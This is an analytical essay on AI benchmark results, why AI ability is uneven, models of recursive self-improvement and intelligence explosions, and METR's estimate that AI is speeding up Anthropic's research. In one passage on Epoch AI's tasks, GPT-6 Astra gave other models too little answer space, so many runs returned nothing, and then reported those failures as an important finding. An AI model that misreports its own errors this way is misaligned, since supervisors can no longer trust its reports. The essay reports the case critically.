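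ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently a system finishes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Whether AI has reached parity here depends on which setup is used. The adapted setup is unfair to rival models that didn't get one, but the perfect score is still a valid result. It can't show a lead over people, though, because the scale stops at 100%.

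Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower. Stewart reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%, so a test that used only this level would have shown near-perfect play. At the hardest level, the same model won 17% of games and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, far below top players.

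The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring paid work. It uses complete projects from freelance websites, with the client's original brief, and human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of projects, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on about 21% each. The best agent in October 2025 met it on 2.5%.

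Parity on this index probably lies somewhat below 100%, since a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project. The odds for the best result rose 27-fold in roughly a year, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1. Another rise of that size at the same pace would bring it to 95% around the end of 2027. Two results are too few to establish a trend, though, and the remaining projects may be harder.

In October, Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, drafting short reports and planning experiments. Stewart says each model got its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without help. Graders then counted how many of the requirements for a human employee each result met. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% on average. In Hong's November retest,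 Fable 5.2 met 82%.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who missed this error would have been worse off than with no report.

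Epoch AI also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The group now partly automates that step. Removing the task was a sensible way to keep the test useful, but the average now covers only work AI can't yet do reliably, so it understates how much of the whole job AI can do. Any test that drops tasks once AI matches people on them will keep showing AI below people until no tasks remain.

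### Why ability is so uneven

The pattern partly follows from what developers can reward. Software can check a proof, and a medical case from a journal comes with a known diagnosis, but a research plan has no answer key. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Even within mathematics, Patel notes, models have progressed most in the parts that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. A training run may be too short to confirm the value of a new concept. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed in an interview how this can take a century.

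However, AI systems don't always do well at work that can be checked. Programmers can test most code automatically, yet Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rate GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, although it came first overall on their 206 professional tasks. An automatic test shows whether a program gives the right output, but reveals little about whether a colleague could maintain it. AI developers may also have worked harder on other skills. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did especially well at software jobs in an earlier test, perhaps because AI developers focus on automating their own work.

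The supply of practice data also varies. Anyone can download mathematics papers and program code, but few companies publish the spreadsheets behind an acquisition. On a test of 101 expert-written tasks in building financial models, GPT-6 Astra has the best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists, 15.8%, when run in OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The same model passed half as many tasks in ChatGPT. So an apparent gap in a model's ability can be partly due to the software around it, which a developer may be able to fix without training a new model.

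Training data doesn't fully explain how well models perform either. Players have written about Slay the Spire for nearly a decade, while its sequel came out only in 2026. If models depended heavily on what they had read, they should do much worse at the sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest level, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest level is easier, and top players win about 95% of games there, but the model was still closer to top players in the sequel than in the original.

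Memory is another weakness. People playing ARC-AGI-3 remember why they made their last move. MindStudio, writing about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, explains that the adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next. If the same feature accounts for GPT-6.2 Astra's gain from 70.3% to 100%, that would be encouraging for developers, because preserving a model's reasoning is easier than improving it. Long projects require models to remember much more, such as what a client disliked months earlier.

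People also get better at a job by doing it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models do the same by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. As of July, they showed little sign of learning from earlier games. This is consistent with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out a new game within one session, because retaining what it learned for the next session is a separate ability. Transformer likewise found models strong when a task came with its full context, and weaker in occupations where people slowly build connections and learn to infer what is left unsaid.

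An employer can easily overlook such gaps, because every human applicant has the missing ability. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiring focuses on what distinguishes one adult from another, such as a qualification, and takes basic memory and perception for granted. Employers can't assume these in AI, so the paper describes systems by 18 basic capabilities, grouped into memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. The results for six systems varied more between capabilities than between model families, so buying a rival company's model would probably not fill the gaps.

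### A job with one weak step

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". People draw opposite conclusions from this unevenness. Some think the weakest necessary skill will hold AI near human level, however good the rest becomes. Others think the rest will be so far ahead by the time the weakest skill catches up that the first general AI will already be superhuman in most respects.

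A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose that a job has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. A competent person gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and so completes the job with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

An AI gets four of the steps right 99.9% of the time, but is weak at the fifth and gets it right with probability *p*. It completes the job with probability

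0.999⁴ × *p* ≈ 0.996 × *p*

| AI's success at the weak step | AI's success at the whole job | Person's success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 78% | 78% | 77% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

While *p* is 50%, making the AI perfect at the other four steps, where it is already better than the person, would raise its success at the job by only 0.2 percentage points. That is the situation at Epoch AI, where good data analysis doesn't save a report if the experiment is misinterpreted. But the AI matches the person on the whole job when *p* reaches about 78%, even though it is still clearly worse at the weak step. When it matches the person at that step too, it fails at the job about a quarter as often as the person does.

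The change in speed is more abrupt. Say that each step takes a person eight hours and the AI six minutes. If a person still has to do the weak step, the job takes 8.4 hours instead of 40, which is almost five times as fast. Once the AI can be trusted with that step as well, the job takes half an hour, which is 80 times as fast. (AI isn't always this quick. In simulations that OpenAI ran of ordinary computer work, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task.)

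Multiplying probabilities is only one way to combine the steps, and it favours the AI. In some work the result is no better than its weakest part. For example, a paper on a dull question is dull even if its analysis is flawless. If the AI chooses questions as well as a typical researcher, its papers will be about as interesting as that researcher's, although it may write a hundred in the same time. For jobs like this, matching people at the last skill would give AI a large lead in speed and cost but hardly any in quality. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask deep questions. This answer holds where someone else has already asked the question, as in most of the mathematics of 2026.

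The scoring method can make a system's weakest skill look decisive or irrelevant. A reader of Hong and colleagues' post mentions a test of ten mental abilities on which GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 57% but scored only about 24% with a formula that penalises uneven profiles. Prunty and colleagues weight each capability by its importance to the job and add up the results. They acknowledge that this doesn't test whether a system reaches the minimum the job requires. An AI with an excellent average could therefore look suitable but fail at the job.

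Sudden changes in individual jobs could add up to a gradual change across the economy. The steps that AI does badly differ from job to job, and AI will master them at different times. At Epoch AI, chart-making passed the threshold in 2026 but experiment design didn't. The Remote Labor Index rose in a similar way, as more projects met the client's standard while many others stayed below it. AI could then remain "near human level" on average for years while spending little time near that level in any particular job.

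The transition would be much more sudden if the lack of a single skill were keeping AI out of many jobs. This may be the case. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work needed, and the answers largely shared a common core. The ratings don't show which of those capabilities AI lacks most, but learning on the job is a plausible candidate, because almost every occupation requires it and the models tested in July showed very little of it.

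If learning on the job turns out to be the last skill AI acquires, AI would probably surpass people at it soon afterward. A new employee learns from one career, while copies of an AI could pool what they learned in thousands of workplaces. AI might stay level with people for longer at judging what is worth doing, because people disagree about it, the evidence arrives slowly, and extra copies would add little if they all shared the same taste.

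## Could AI that does AI research speed up the move past human level?

AI research is a job that people do mostly on computers. Unlike automating a job such as accounting, automating AI research would produce better AI, which could then do more and better research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason to expect a shorter near-human interval than the trends in computing power suggest.

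### From Good's argument to Bostrom's ratio

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

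In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a numerical example of AI speeding up its own progress. In his example, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nothing except thinking takes time.

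The philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% better than itself, nothing in the argument stops the growth. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

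Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the same problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving an AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". AI adds to the effort as it improves, and after a point he calls the "crossover" it supplies most of it. If difficulty stays constant and effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also falls, it grows faster than that. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks about the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the difficulty rises, which neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky could measure.

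### A model of the loop

Recent work borrows a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of hardware, and let *R* be research effort. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *S*^(1−*b*)

The constant *c* sets the pace. The exponent *a* measures how much adding researchers helps. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly research gets harder. If *b* is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, each doubling takes the same team twice as long as the one before.

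Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *S*^(1+*a*−*b*)

Dividing by *S* gives a growth rate of *c* × *S*^(*a*−*b*). Each time *S* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*a*−*b*), so each doubling takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the last. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good. If the first takes six months, the ten work out as follows.

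| *a* − *b* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 115% | 21 months | 10 years |

Even the slowest of these is fast compared with a human team that never grows, which would need 511 years with *b* = 1. Developers have kept progress steady so far by hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

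At *a* − *b* = 0.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula makes *S* infinite after 3.9 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Such a formula may fit for a while, as exponential growth fits the early spread of a disease, and then fail as some limit approaches.

The model also leaves out quality of thought. Because *S* measures efficiency, Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers keeps growing but they don't necessarily get cleverer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. A developer could use the same efficiency gains to train a more capable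 AI, though nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one.

### Research that gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on *b*. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

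Whether progress accelerates depends on *a* as well as *b*, although people often cite these figures against an intelligence explosion. Researchers usually report the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. A feedback loop with those returns would have accelerated, even though research on chips became far harder. For the whole economy, *r* is only about 0.3.

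The figure for chips is too generous for AI software, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which also buy equipment. A loop that runs on fixed hardware gets more researchers but no more equipment.

The usual reply to Bloom and colleagues is that developers can multiply AI researchers far faster than universities can train people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours, so the company could run

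10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million

researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. It takes for granted that an expert AI researcher would cost no more to run than the models of today. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the AI workforce could then grow a hundredfold in months or years, an expansion that took the American research workforce seven decades.

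However, twenty million researchers may not be much more useful than one million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that in growth models, research can be split into parallel tasks without limit, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. No one has tested that assumption on workforces this large. Some problems have to be solved in order, so extra researchers can't start on the second step until the first is finished. According to the essay, a technological explosion is still probable once AI does the research.

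### Estimates of the returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after AI takes over AI research, even with no new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this acceleration. Epoch AI has also made estimates, but Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents them as shakier than most people in the debate realise. For computer chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an *r* slightly below 1. Tadepalli compares these figures with a new estimate.

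| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

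Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also share weaknesses that more data of the same kind would not fix. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published in a field, which misses unpublished work inside companies and ideas from neighbouring fields. Most estimates measure the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have needed bigger computers, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true *r* higher.

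Tadepalli's figure is close to the threshold between the two outcomes. The central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07. But the yearly efficiency gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, so with the same growth in staff, *r* could be anything from 0.5 to 2.3. In a simulation that drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, software progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the choice of ranges.

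Predicting the speed requires separate values for *a* and *b*. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

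An *a* of 1.40 is suspiciously high, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In growth models, *a* is normally at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. With *a* = 1 and the same *r*, *b* is about 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast. The bigger doubt is whether *r* would stay above 1 for that long. The historical data can't settle this because they come from a period when people did the research and computing power kept growing.

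### Experiments need computing power

Automated AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. If thinking can substitute for experiments, millions of these researchers could make do with few experiments by choosing and designing them well. If it can't, they will mostly be waiting for computers to become available.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, whereas above 1, plenty of the other input can make up for the shortage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to computers between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

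The same data produced opposite results depending on how the computing input was measured. When it was measured as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so computing and researchers were good substitutes. When it was measured as the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

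The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If they need raw computing, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do with a good substitute. But if they need full-scale experiments, they were spending more on something that had become expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

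Neither result deserves much trust. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as the computing used for training. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but outsiders don't know whether it was, since their estimates of experiment computing range from a third of training computing to nine times as much.

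Even when σ is below 1, the limit can be high. If thinking and computing start with equal weight, unlimited thinking speeds up research by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.83, the cap on the speed-up is about 30 times, the figure *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With σ = 0.5 the cap is 2 times, and with σ = 0 there is no speed-up. Research has continued while the ratio of computing power to researchers changed by orders of magnitude, which counts against the lowest values of σ. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on full-scale experiments, because their number has changed much less.

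Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. That helps if small experiments are enough. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, better algorithms improve both equally, and a developer with fixed hardware can still run only the same number of experiments. To escape this limit, AI would have to get better at predicting from small experiments what will work at full scale. Josephson reports evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that this is difficult, because the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, helps large models a lot but small ones only a little. Developers may have found such methods mainly because they were building ever larger models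 and had little reason to look for others.

### Slow steps and missing skills

Better chips would ease the shortage of computing power, but designing them, building factories and manufacturing them takes years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore model a wider loop, in which AI also helps hardware research and a richer economy pays for more research on both software and hardware. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI took over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still became infinite within six years. As with the simpler formula, the infinite growth is not a forecast, but the simulation shows that automating a small share of other work can speed up growth a lot when advances in software, hardware and the wider economy reinforce one another.

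Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some leading models. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the "generation time", and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Generation times range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a new technology for printing chips. Ord expects progress to accelerate until the generation time can't fall any further, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

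A floor like this rules out infinite growth in a finite time but may hardly delay the move past human level. In the table above, with *a* − *b* = 0.2, the last four doublings each take less than three months. If each took three months instead, all ten doublings would take 3.2 years rather than 2.9.

Tasks that AI can't yet do are a more serious obstacle. Jones (2025), a paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, shows that the speed of research depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the tasks in AI research. If nothing can make up for those tasks, the best a company can do is move all its people to them, and research goes at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone. In Tadepalli's model, where σ is 0.61 and plenty of other work can partly make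 up for the human tasks, the limit is

10^(1/(1−0.61)) ≈ 370 times

As AI masters more tasks, these limits rise. Lasting acceleration therefore requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, and finds the pace fast enough in 85% of the simulated cases. Efficiency improves fast enough in 56%. The task estimate relies on the length of a task being a good guide to whether AI can do it. If the last task left to humans is a short one, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's computing, longer time horizons are of little help in predicting when AI will manage it.

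Partial automation could also cause short spurts of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, so even a perfect programmer could only double the code's speed. If training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Progress would look explosive for a few months and then depend on the stage that AI couldn't improve.

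### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most general case against the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and physical resources run out. Exponential growth in computing power, he adds, has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, and expect it to level off in an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite.

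Other feedback loops support Thorstad's argument. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that evolution improves its own machinery, including mutation rates and mate choice, but has never exploded. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 to about 2015, until the market was saturated.

Long acceleration has at least one precedent, however. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over most of the past million years. More people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to support more people. That acceleration ended in the twentieth century, but only after the population had grown by several orders of magnitude. Progress in chess is also linear only when measured in rating points, which weakens the argument from linear gains.

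The best reply to Thorstad is that AI could spend only a short time near human level even if his argument is entirely right. He rejects the claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but AI might need far less growth than that to pass the best human experts.

### Naam's argument from the strength of the loop

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI is already helping to improve itself, but argues from current data that this feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He argues that steady progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that AI's help may be needed just to keep up the present pace as research gets harder. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have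 repeatedly underestimated AI.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% better algorithms. They also put *r* at roughly 1, so 15% better algorithms take 15% more research effort. In their model, the loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI useful enough to increase total research effort by 15%.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this is

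4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. For the shortfall to be as large as Naam says, AI would have to have raised total research effort by only about 30% to 60% over the whole period. That is quite possible, because coding is only part of research and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

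But an average over past models is a poor guide to the next ones. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a lot. Each extra point should keep contributing more as AI takes over more of the work, and its contribution could rise sharply when AI masters a task that was holding up the rest. Naam's argument therefore gives good reason to think the loop couldn't sustain itself in September 2026, but weak reason to think it won't in 2028.

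In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects AI to soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects, even without an explosion.

### How a short burst could end the near-human interval

Much of the debate is about whether *r* is above 1, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating. But how long AI stays near human level may depend more on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over. Suppose software has been doubling in quality every six months, and replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones makes progress ten times as fast at first. The next doubling would then take 18 days. The table shows how long larger gains would take with no growth in hardware.

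| What happens | 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up; software keeps doubling every six months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold speed-up, then *a* − *b* = 0.2 | 1.7 months | 2.8 months | 3.5 months |
| Tenfold speed-up, then *a* − *b* = −0.2 | 2.4 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Tenfold speed-up, then effort stops growing (*b* = 1) | 5 months | 5 years | 50 years |

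If *a* − *b* = −0.2, progress slows from the first day, and there is no intelligence explosion in the technical sense. But the software still becomes 1,000 times better in a year, which people outside the company would find hard to tell from an explosion.

The last row describes a hard bottleneck, such as a fixed number of experiments. The burst then fades so quickly that a hundredfold gain takes longer than it would have at the old pace. In this case the interval depends on how much effective compute separates a typical expert from a top one. If the gap is tenfold, a five-month burst would take AI past the best people. If it is a hundredfold or more, most of the gain would have to come from new hardware, which currently multiplies effective compute by almost four each year.

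These figures are based on the assumption that better software makes AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up only in work that is easy to check, including improving algorithms. AI could then improve quickly at AI research while remaining near human level at most other work. But an AI that was superhuman only at AI research might discover how AI can learn from few examples, and its successors could then master most other jobs quickly.

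## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI already does part of the research that produces better AI, and in 2026 several groups measured how much it helps. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI's help was probably the main reason. Yet AI systems did badly when researchers asked them to invent a training method on their own. These findings are consistent because people at Anthropic still direct most of the research and use AI to do it faster.

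### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

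METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Most but not all of the team agreed on this estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

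The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2 times |

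The main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The figure is lower with all developers' models, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

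Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. Suppose its scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. Its pace would have increased by a factor of 1.9, but if its normal pace was 13 points a year, the increase over normal would be only a factor of about 1.5.

A single lucky jump now looks less likely than it did in the spring, when Todd suspected that Claude Mythos Preview might be a fluke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could still support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise went on as before. But the scores of recent unreleased models don't fit that view, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

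Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

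Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Such a small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but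 agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

### How METR estimated AI's share

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

METR arrived at the 80% partly by ruling out other causes. Internal data let it confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the change. It then asked Anthropic's staff about other causes, and they disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher said the team used to skip some experiments because programming a single idea took so long, and that AI now lets them test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

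METR concluded that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI explained most of the faster pace. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, not the result of an experiment or formula. Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

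Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI's share is below half. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

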